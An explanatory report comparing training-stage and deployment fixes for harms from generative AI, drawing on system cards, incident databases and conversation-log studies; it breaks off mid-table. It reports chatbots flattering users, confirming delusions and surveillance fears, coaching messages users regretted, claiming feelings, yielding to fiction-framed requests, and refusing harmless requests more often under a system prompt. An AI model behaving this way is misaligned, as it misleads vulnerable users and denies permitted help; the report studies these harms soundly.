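# Training-stage fixes and the harms that arise when people use generative AI

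## How a generative model reaches its users, and which harms are in question

Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The most familiar are chatbots, which run on large language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People consult chatbots about homework, code, illness and loneliness. Sometimes the person who asks comes to harm or uses the answer to harm someone else.

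Developers can try to prevent this before or after release. A training-stage fix changes the model's data or training before release. The developer can inspect the data (a dataset audit), remove some of it (data filtering), or train the model further towards answers that people prefer (preference fine-tuning). A deployment measure is anything a company or government does around the finished model, such as standing instructions, automatic filters, interface design, access rules, monitoring or legal duties. Users see only the combined result, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one kind of measure to the other.

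### From crawled text to a chatbot

Claude Opus 5, which the American company Anthropic released in July 2026, shows the division between training and use. Anthropic has released newer models, but its documents for this one cover the whole path from data to product.

A generative model's path to its users starts with the collection of training data. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the training data held more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The data came from public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages; licensed and private datasets; printed texts that Anthropic acquired; text and images generated by other AI models; and Anthropic's own web crawler, which gathered pages between March 2024 and July 2026. Some also came from the chats of users who had agreed or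 had sent feedback. People outside the company have a little influence at this stage, since website owners can tell the crawler to stay away and users can withhold permission.

Developers then filter the data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, mentions removing duplicates and using classifiers, which are separate models that sort material into categories. The training summary has one sentence on illegal content, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It gives no amounts or thresholds, so readers cannot tell from it whether, for instance, false claims about medicines stayed in the data. Later disclosures don't seem to have gone further. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi found no meaningful change in the training description that Anthropic published with its November 2026 models.

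In pretraining, the developer trains the model on this material, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The resulting program can continue almost any text, including a health forum's bad advice. Preference fine-tuning then pushes it towards being a useful assistant. Usually, people compare answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the developer uses its score as the reward in further training. Anthropic pays crowd workers to make such choices, and it guides all of this later training by a document of values that it calls Claude's constitution.

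The parameters stop changing at release, and everything after that is deployment. Companies can use Opus 5 through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. The public can use claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site for adults, where Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic also runs classifiers on live traffic, investigates some of it afterwards, and publishes a Usage Policy that prohibits certain uses. It says in a statement of its commitments that it regularly updates the policy and the classifiers based on how people use its models.

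| Stage | What happens | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | The developer crawls, licenses, buys and generates data | The developer; website owners and users can withhold theirs |
| Filtering | The developer removes duplicates and unwanted material | The developer |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text | The developer |
| Preference fine-tuning | The model learns which answers people or graders prefer | The developer, with the workers whose choices it uses |
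| System prompt and interface | The model gets instructions and the user gets a screen | Whoever runs the product: Anthropic on claude.ai, its customer on the API |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Software and staff look for prohibited or risky use | The developer; a customer can add its own |
| Usage rules and access | The developer decides who may use the model and for what | The developer, within the law |

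The table describes a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without a system prompt or classifier and can also retrain it.

Anthropic's most capable models show how much the later rows can vary while the earlier ones stay fixed. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two are "the same underlying model". Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

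Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the API with no system prompt and again with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, graders judged the model's behaviour appropriate throughout in 69% of conversations without the prompt and 90% with it (each figure plus or minus 9 points). The rate rose from 86% to 99% on child safety and stayed at 91% on election integrity. A small drawback of the prompt was that refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%.

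The self-harm results for other Claude models are a clearer example. Without a system prompt, the five models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 54% and 69%. Adding the claude.ai prompt raised the scores of the four models available there by 21 to 38 points each. So on this test the prompt made more difference than the choice of model. Anthropic similarly reports in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that these models had got worse in some self-harm conversations, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed the problem. Customers who build on the API don't get that prompt, but Anthropic encourages them to write comparable instructions.

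The API figures for Opus 5 average over two settings, one in which the model reasons at length before it answers and one in which it doesn't. The claude.ai figures include only the first, which may account for some of the gain. Anthropic also ran these tests without its live classifiers, so the results don't describe the full product. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports comparable results on child safety and mental health for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

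### Harms that no single answer contains

A grader can recognise some bad outputs, such as a racial slur, without knowing who read them. Other problems, such as manipulation, unhealthy attachment or over-reliance, develop through repeated contact with a model. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these interaction harms. It describes a person who talks to an AI companion every day for months. That person's mood and decisions may shift even though every reply would pass a standard safety test.

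Their definition depends on sustained use. A slightly wider definition works better for comparing fixes, in which an interaction harm is any harm that depends on how a person uses or responds to a model, not just on the output. This includes harm from a single wrong answer about a medicine, because the error hurts someone only if a person takes the medicine based on it.

Ibrahim and colleagues give two reasons why tests of single answers miss these harms. The harm may be cumulative, as when flattery that is harmless in one reply becomes harmful over two hundred. Or the behaviour may appear only late in a conversation. They cite experiments in which models expressed selfhood and emotion disproportionately after the opening reply. Standard test sets also treat all users alike, although a novice, an expert and a person in crisis write different things, and models adapt their answers to what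 they can infer about the user.

Developers have partly met this criticism. In Anthropic's self-harm test, for example, another Claude model plays the user over many turns, following a persona, aims and tactics specified by a policy expert. Ibrahim and colleagues would accept such a test as interactive if the simulated user behaves realistically. But they also complain that most multi-turn tests involve a user with bad intentions, and Anthropic describes its own as conversations in which the simulated user tries to steer the model towards a harmful outcome. Everyday use that gradually becomes harmful gets less attention.

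Even with a realistic simulated user, finding manipulative language in a transcript doesn't establish that the language changed anyone's decision. For that, someone has to measure people. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that once an experiment with people has linked a given model behaviour to a given effect on users, cheaper tests can check for the behaviour alone.

### Testing false medical information at three layers

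In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) sort safety tests into three layers, each covering more of the setting than the last. They borrow from safety engineering, where checking each component separately stopped being enough once people and software began to interact in complicated ways. Capability tests examine the model and its parts, including the training data. Human interaction tests examine the people who use the model and what happens to them. Systemic impact tests examine the institutions, economy and environment around the model. Testers can work on all three layers at once.

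Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and it answers that it's fine. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

At the capability layer, a tester would ask the model many medical questions and count the false answers, checking them against a reference source or having doctors judge them. This test is quick and repeatable, but it becomes outdated when medical knowledge changes, as Weidinger and colleagues illustrate with Covid-19. False answers also aren't always dangerous, because people ignore plainly absurd claims. Plausible errors are more worrying, and how plausible an error seems depends partly on the reader.

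Testing at the human interaction layer requires human participants. An experiment might randomly assign people to use a chatbot or their usual sources, give each a medical scenario, and record what they believe afterwards and what they would do. It could also vary the screen design, such as by including or omitting a prominent suggestion to ask a pharmacist. It should also check whether participants come to reject true information, since Weidinger and colleagues count that as a harm of misinformation. Ethics limits these experiments because researchers may not let participants take the wrong medication.

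At the systemic layer, the tester would study a population after the model's release. The tester would ask whether hospitals see more bleeding from drug interactions, whether patients trust pharmacists less, and how much of the medical text on the web is now false and machine-written. These questions come closest to the harm that matters, but they are the hardest to answer because so much else changes over the same months.

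Results can differ between layers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2 in 100 medical questions, and half of the people who get one act on it, so 1 question in 100 leads to a dangerous act. The developer then retrains the model and halves the errors to 1 in 100. But users notice that the model is more reliable and stop checking its answers, so everyone who gets a dangerous answer now acts on it. The capability test shows half as many errors, but there is still one dangerous act per 100 questions. Whether people really respond this way is an empirical question that can't be settled with a capability test.

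Most testing has nevertheless stayed at the first layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of the safety evaluations in their team's survey tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The survey stops in October 2023, so the shares may have changed since. Differences in access partly explain this distribution. Weidinger and colleagues consider model developers best placed to test capability, and the companies that run applications best placed to study use, because they hold the data on it. They look to governments and other outside bodies to evaluate effects on society.

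The two groups disagree about simulated users. Weidinger and colleagues held in 2023 that a test at the human interaction layer always requires human participants. Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulations validated by experiments with people, and see them as valuable where a real experiment would be unethical. The later position seems right, but it depends entirely on the validation being sound.

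### Three ways to come to harm

False medical information can injure people by quite different routes, and a fix that closes one may leave the others open.

The woman on warfarin is a user whom the model's wrong output harmed, and a better output would have protected her. The same is true of a user whose delusion a model agrees with, although the fault may lie in a whole conversation rather than in one sentence.

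Now suppose she asks about paracetamol, gets a correct answer that includes the daily limit, and takes twice that amount. She has misused a sound output, so there is no error in the model for a developer to correct. Further training might still help, for instance by making the model put the limit first or ask what else she takes, but that would change how the model deals with people rather than correct a fact.

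A seller of a fake cancer cure asks a model for twenty moving testimonials from patients, and a stranger who reads them stops her treatment. She is a third party, someone harmed by a system she never chose to use, and the cause is the seller's intent. The model may write well, but it has no information about the purpose, since a novelist could send the same request. Anthropic's testers encountered this problem with Opus 5, whose failures in several areas clustered in requests that the simulated user had presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up.

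Ibrahim and colleagues instead separate deliberate misuse from unintended harm, and divide unintended harm into harm to the user and harm to others. Harm to the user includes both the wrong answer about ibuprofen and the ignored limit on paracetamol. This report must treat those two separately because only the ibuprofen case has a false output for training to correct. Unintended harm to others, as when a manager trusts a model's biased judgment and unfairly rejects a job applicant, fits none of the three cases, because the applicant is a third party but nobody meant to harm her.

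Bad behaviour and misuse are not always easy to tell apart. In conversations about disordered eating, Opus 5 often calculated calorie totals and body mass index to convince users that their condition was serious. Specialists advise against drawing attention to such numbers, even when they are correct. If the user has disclosed an eating disorder, it is reasonable to count this as bad behaviour by the model, because the information that made the answer harmful was in the conversation. If nothing in the conversation suggested an eating disorder, the output was sound and the harm came from a circumstance the model could not detect.

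The question for each of these cases is whether a change in training reduces the harm that occurs or only improves a test score. A full answer would compare people who use the model with the change to people who use it without, keep the rest of the product the same, and count injuries, false beliefs or victims. For harm to third parties, the count has to include people who never opened the chatbot. Deployment measures have to meet the same standard. The rise from 69% to 90% in Anthropic's self-harm test shows only a change in what a model wrote to simulated users, as would an equal rise from better training.

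## What incident records show about who is harmed and how

Nobody has a full count of the people harmed by generative AI. The closest substitutes are incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases in which an AI system caused or may have caused harm. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and reviewers check them by hand. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile a third collection from news articles.

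*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examines 499 incidents from the two hand-checked databases. The team released a first version in May and published the study in October with the same counts.

### Coding 499 incidents by hand

The researchers merged the two databases and kept only the incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD collection because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers then recorded each incident's type of output, up to two groups harmed, up to two harms and every failure mode that applied. A failure mode is the technical or human fault that led to an incident, and the coders looked for the fault that contributed "most proximally", meaning closest to the harm in the chain of events. They practised together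 on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

The list of failure modes began as an older list of engineering failures. That list had no entries for the many incidents that depended on what a user did, so new ones were added. The final list has 14 failure modes in four groups.

| Group (total) | Failure mode | Times coded |
| --- | --- | --- |
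| Use (301) | Malicious use: someone uses the system to harm others | 198 |
| | Undisclosed or unwelcome use where people expected human work | 80 |
| | Improper use: unchecked output in work that needs professional training or standards | 23 |
| | Contested use: it is unclear whether anyone used AI | 7 |
| Development and evaluation (118) | Hallucination: false claims presented as fact | 56 |
| | Output that doesn't fit the setting, such as gibberish | 36 |
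| | Misbehaviour in response to prompts designed to cause it | 19 |
| | Safety guardrails that fail or create a new problem | 13 |
| | Errors of common sense | 2 |
| Design (112) | Problematic collection or use of data, for example without consent | 86 |
| | Poor-quality training data | 25 |
| | Heavy demands on resources | 3 |
| Release (9) | A use that the developer failed to anticipate | 6 |
| | Too little information about what the system can and can't do | 3 |

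Three of the group totals are slightly smaller than the sums of their rows. For example, the use rows add up to 308, but the group total is 301. Each incident is probably counted only once per group, even if it has two failure modes in that group. If so, 301 of the 499 incidents (60%) involved a use-related failure. Malicious use appeared in 40% of incidents, hallucination in 11% and poor-quality training data in 5%.

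The coders assigned 557 failure modes to 499 incidents. If every incident got at least one, at most 58 incidents (12%) got two or more, although Li and colleagues write that harm often involves two or more failures in combination. The group totals add up to 540, so at most 41 incidents had failure modes from different groups. At least 260 of the 301 use-related incidents therefore had no recorded failure mode from another group.

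### A fault in use can have a remedy in training

The counts don't establish that 60% of incidents are beyond the reach of training-stage fixes. Coders assign a failure mode according to where the fault lay, but the best remedy may lie elsewhere. For example, they would record the fake cancer cure seller's request for testimonials as malicious use. Preference fine-tuning might still have made the model refuse her, though perhaps it would have refused a novelist too. A classifier in the product might also have blocked her request. The code would be the same whether one, both or neither of these worked.

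Looking for the fault closest to the harm makes this problem worse, because the user usually acts last in a case of misuse. Earlier faults are also harder to see, since a news story about a cloned voice is unlikely to explain how the developer chose its data or tested its safeguards. Li and colleagues suspect that such faults are underreported, partly because companies have little incentive or duty to publish them. Some of the 260 incidents probably had a second fault that the coders could not have found.

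When the coders recorded two faults, fixing either one might have prevented the harm. For example, when people submitted invented citations to a court, the coders recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the model had made up the citations and the people had failed to check them.

The more technical-sounding groups are no better a guide to what training can fix. The 86 incidents about data collection include many complaints that a developer took someone's work or personal information. These harms don't depend on how anyone uses the model, so they aren't interaction harms. Leaving out all 86 would raise the use-related share to between 63% and 73%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Failed guardrails count as a development fault, although some guardrails are filters that a company adds to the finished product. Poor-quality training data, the most obvious target for auditing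 and filtering, is in the design group, which Li and colleagues say safety features and better implementation can't address.

Even when a fault arises from how people use a model, a deployment measure might not have prevented the harm. In the cases of fake nude images where the researchers knew which tool was used, the tool ran on an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion. The developer of such a model can't impose a system prompt or classifiers on the people who run it, so its best chance to influence the result is before release.

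Li and colleagues similarly infer the remedy from the fault when they discuss testing. They argue that capability tests mostly address harms to people who interact with a system, and that protecting everyone else requires tests of human interaction. But a capability test can measure how often an image generator complies with requests for fake nudes, which matters a great deal to third parties. They also want policymakers and developers to prioritise non-technical measures, such as teaching the public about AI. Such teaching could reduce improper use, which they coded 23 times, and might help people recognise fakes, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster who already knows what the system can do.

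In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues caused most of the incidents. In the published version, from October, they reported only an association and described their analysis as "strictly correlative".

### Why most of the recorded victims were third parties

Most of the 499 incidents harmed third parties. The most common harm was to autonomy, which the coders recorded 178 times. This included 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 69 in which people lost control of their intellectual property or likeness. In all but one of these autonomy cases, the victim was someone other than the user. The coders recorded political and economic harms 106 times, and all but one affected society at large.

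Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images, account for much of this. Fraudsters imitated executives' voices to steal from companies, and other people made pornographic images of victims without their knowledge. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market. Less dramatic cases also had outside victims, such as several magazines that closed their online submissions because they received so many poor machine-written stories.

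This result follows partly from how the failure modes are defined. Malicious use means use that helps to harm others, so its 198 incidents almost necessarily have third-party victims. Undisclosed use tends to wrong readers, artists or teachers who expected human work, and careless data collection wrongs the people whose data the developer took. These three failure modes make up 364 of the 557 codes.

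A rule about severity may have pushed the count further in the same direction. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the group affected. They could therefore have left out harm to a single user and recorded harm to a community or to society instead.

Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users and others who interacted with a system. It was common among the 219 incidents that text systems produced. For images, video, audio and mixed output, malicious use was the most common failure mode. A study of chatbots alone would probably have found a larger share of harmed users.

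### Other collections give different answers

Velázquez and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), which used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, the paper found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system and that most harms were not malicious. Autonomy harms were the most common in both studies.

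Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the technology. This is plausible, since a malicious user can do much less with a program that scores loan applications than with one that can imitate a voice. They cite research on speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues (2024), who found that most harms fell on people other than the user. But that research drew on only 35 incidents, and cloned voices are unusually well suited to impersonation.

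Differences in coding may explain some of the gap. Like the study by Velázquez and colleagues, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers AI incidents of all kinds. Its cases come from the AI Incident Database, and users were not the vast majority of those harmed. The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some overlap. The paper counts as the public people going about ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. A traveller whose face is scanned by a border camera could therefore count as interacting with the system in one study and as a member of the public in another.

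Malicious use is also prominent in a newer collection that isn't limited to generative AI. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts incidents into seven domains of risk. Malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents, or 38%, and system failures for 314. The 38% share is close to the 40% in the Carnegie Mellon data. Generative AI may have come to dominate the general record by then, or Velázquez and colleagues may have defined malice more narrowly, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell.

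*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, classified the tactics people used in approximately 200 misuse incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Because the sample includes only misuse, it can help explain how people abuse these systems but can't be used to estimate what share of all harm comes from misuse.

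A much larger analysis from November 2026 seems at first to contradict the Carnegie Mellon study. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 incidents of all kinds from the two hand-checked databases and the OECD's. Language models did most of the coding, and they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The researchers then focused on 1,901 incidents they could match to the financial filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator. Using the three layers described earlier, they traced 1,107 of these (58%) to the system's capabilities, 472 (25%) to human interaction and 315 to systemic effects. By contrast, Li and colleagues place their use-related failures, with a 60% share, largely at the human interaction layer.

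The samples are too different for a direct comparison. Allmendinger and colleagues include, for example, crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software and a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. Their matched sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents in the full collection than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. They also don't count a person using AI privately as a deployer, so a deepfake that someone makes at home enters the matched sample only if the researchers can link it to a registered company's system. About three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involve no registered company, and excluding them probably removes much of the misuse that Li and colleagues found.

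### Uneven reporting and missing denominators

An incident reaches a database only if someone notices it and makes it public. The OECD's collection depends on journalists because it detects incidents in a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sensational subjects such as deepfakes may get too much coverage, while people who secretly use AI at work have good reason not to disclose it. Large companies in English-speaking countries are also overrepresented.

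Incident records contain few reports from the people closest to the systems. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found too little reporting by developers and users. In Allmendinger and colleagues' matched sample of 1,901 incidents, companies reported only 33 in their own filings.

Uneven reporting could reverse the ranking of failure modes. Suppose the databases captured one in 10 harmful deepfakes but only one in 1,000 harmful false answers. If all 198 cases of malicious use were deepfakes, they would represent 1,980 actual cases, while the 56 hallucination cases would represent 56,000. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true ones.

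The choice of database also greatly affects how many incidents a study counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving people under 18, of which 1,143 come from the OECD. Excluding that source, as Li and colleagues did, would leave only 188.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that raw counts depend on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm and how likely someone is to report it. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these figures and treats rising counts as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. But if AI use grew more than 2.4-fold over those two years, as the count did, and reporting habits stayed the same, each use became less likely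 to cause a recorded harm. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The year of an incident can also be uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the date the database listed the case under for 865 of their 1,901 incidents, because the records didn't state when the harm began.

For self-driving cars, researchers can divide crashes by the distance driven. Deepfakes have no equivalent measure of use, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) substitutes the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Popularity among programmers is a poor guide to how many people use a ready-made deepfake website. The paper also uses web searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention. When searches rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, the expected number of incidents rose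 by 88%. This estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.121), so it does not establish that publicity inflates the record.

### Possible harms and slow harms

An entry in an incident database doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. Where a report left this unclear, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* similarly includes incidents with only a credible worst-case risk to a child. Counting possible harms makes sense for spotting dangers early, but the totals then mix them with proven injuries.

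Incident records can miss slow harms. Both hand-checked databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". A person who gradually stops thinking critically, or who comes to depend on a companion chatbot, may never experience an event that a journalist could report. Among the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues recorded overreliance once and addiction once. The human-computer interaction domain in the MIT data, which covers overreliance, contains only 42 of the 1,498 incidents.

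Li and colleagues accept that these cumulative harms may fall largely on users and could change the balance between users and third parties. Their finding that most victims were third parties therefore applies to reported harms, which were mostly sudden. Conversation logs and trials are better suited to finding harms that build up slowly.

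## What conversation logs and trials show about harm to users

Incident databases contain only reported harm. Conversation logs are more complete, because a company that runs a chatbot stores what its users and its model write whether or not anyone complains. But a log can't confirm what happens outside the conversation. If a man writes that he left his wife because the chatbot told him to, a researcher can't tell from the log whether he left her, or whether he would have left her anyway. To answer the second question, the researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who didn't use the chatbot, ideally from a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance.

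### Rating 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and one of those two did all the analysis. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same data, although the team published the instructions it gave to the models that rated the conversations.

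The team wanted to measure "disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person in a given situation believes something false, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that isn't her own view, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

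The team could rarely tell a person's values from a log, so they mostly rated disempowerment potential, the potential for one of these three things to happen in a conversation. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient. This creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly. A high rating therefore indicates risk, and many of the people in highly rated conversations may not have been harmed.

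AI models read the sampled conversations so that no person had to. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. It also discarded those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study offers little evidence about harm to third parties. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of potential: distortion of beliefs about reality, of value judgments, and of actions. It also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as an expression of regret or a step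 taken on a false belief. Finally, it summarised what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

A severe rating for reality distortion required Claude to do something like confirm a delusion or conspiracy theory as fact, or supply made-up information. Sharma and colleagues multiplied two of their rates by a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day to show how many conversations a small percentage can represent. The table adds the same calculation for signs of actual distortion.

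| Finding | Share of conversations | At 100 million a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The right-hand column applies Claude's rates from one week of December 2025 to every chatbot, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies. It also counts conversations, so 76,000 could mean 76,000 people or a much smaller number who come back several times a day. Vulnerability is also not an effect of the chatbot, since somebody in a crisis may open Claude because of the crisis.

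Rates were much higher on personal subjects, partly because that comparison uses a lower threshold. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A moderate rating can mean that the user regularly asks Claude who is in the right, or delegates a few significant decisions. Some of the 8% may be people asking for advice as they would ask a friend.

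The reliability of the rates depends on how well Opus rates conversations, which was checked only on a small sample. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

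This problem is worse for rare events. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 200 of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Other errors could make the rates too low. In a separate check, Haiku had discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who act on bad advice often don't return to tell the chatbot. That seems right about undetected cases, but they don't know how many of the detected ones are false. They warn against reading any of the rates as precise.

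The summaries may be more useful than the rates. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user thinks or wants even when doing so is inaccurate or unwise. In some conversations, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude told them the evidence was certain. The users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built further beliefs on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

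In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of the world and appeared to have acted on them, for instance by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most still held these beliefs at the end of the log. In another group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately.

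These cases come closest to showing that Claude harmed someone, but the study has no comparison group. A person who fears surveillance might have confronted his family even if Claude hadn't agreed with him, perhaps a little later. The association between the four circumstances and disempowerment has the same weakness. Attached or vulnerable users had more conversations with signs of distortion, which could mean that the same answers affect them more strongly or that they bring riskier questions.

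Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The cause is unclear. A new model could be responsible, but the increase unfolded over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving feedback.

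### Whether ratings and preference models discourage such answers

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which allowed a test that bears directly on training. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief, which makes sense if they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that didn't fit their values, often because they already regretted it.

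A developer that rewarded a model for thumbs up could therefore end up rewarding some of this behaviour, which is part of the wider problem of models learning to agree with users. The comparison doesn't establish that users liked the distortion itself, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message.

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations in which the last message invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew one from Haiku when its system prompt encouraged such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without that prompt, then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers selected the answer that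 the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches of these answers. This imitates training, since a larger batch gives the preference model more influence over the result.

The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the batches grew, so on these prompts the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much. The team only selected among existing answers and didn't retrain a model. If training works the same way, more training with this preference model would leave the behaviour about where it was, and a developer who wanted to reduce it would have to reward something else.

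It's also debatable whether all the answers that counted as disempowering were worse. In one example, a user who has a report due, laundry to do and hasn't eaten by 1 pm asks the assistant to decide for him. Both answers tell him to eat first, but the preference model gave 0.838 to the one that uses plain orders and −0.139 to the one that leaves the decision to him. The orders may well be kinder to someone who is too tired to think and has asked for a decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes judged two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "you know best". The test therefore partly measures tone, and a better score on it wouldn't necessarily help anyone.

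### The chat histories of 19 people who reported harm

A random sample of single conversations contains few severe cases and can't show how they develop over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026), a study led from Stanford University, instead examines the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The users or their families provided the histories. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists had already written about some of them. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. In 81% of the chats the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

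The researchers read samples of the logs, discussed what recurred and settled on 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot does in a message.

| Category | Codes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 6 | The chatbot sums up the user's view to signal understanding, calls an idea historic, or explains away counterevidence |
| Relationship | 4 | The user or the chatbot expresses romantic interest or friendship |
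| Harm | 8 | The user mentions suicide or violence; the chatbot discourages it, assists it or acknowledges the feelings behind it |
| Delusion | 8 | The user treats the chatbot as conscious; the chatbot claims to have feelings or endorses an impossible belief |
| Mental health | 2 | The user mentions isolation or a diagnosis |

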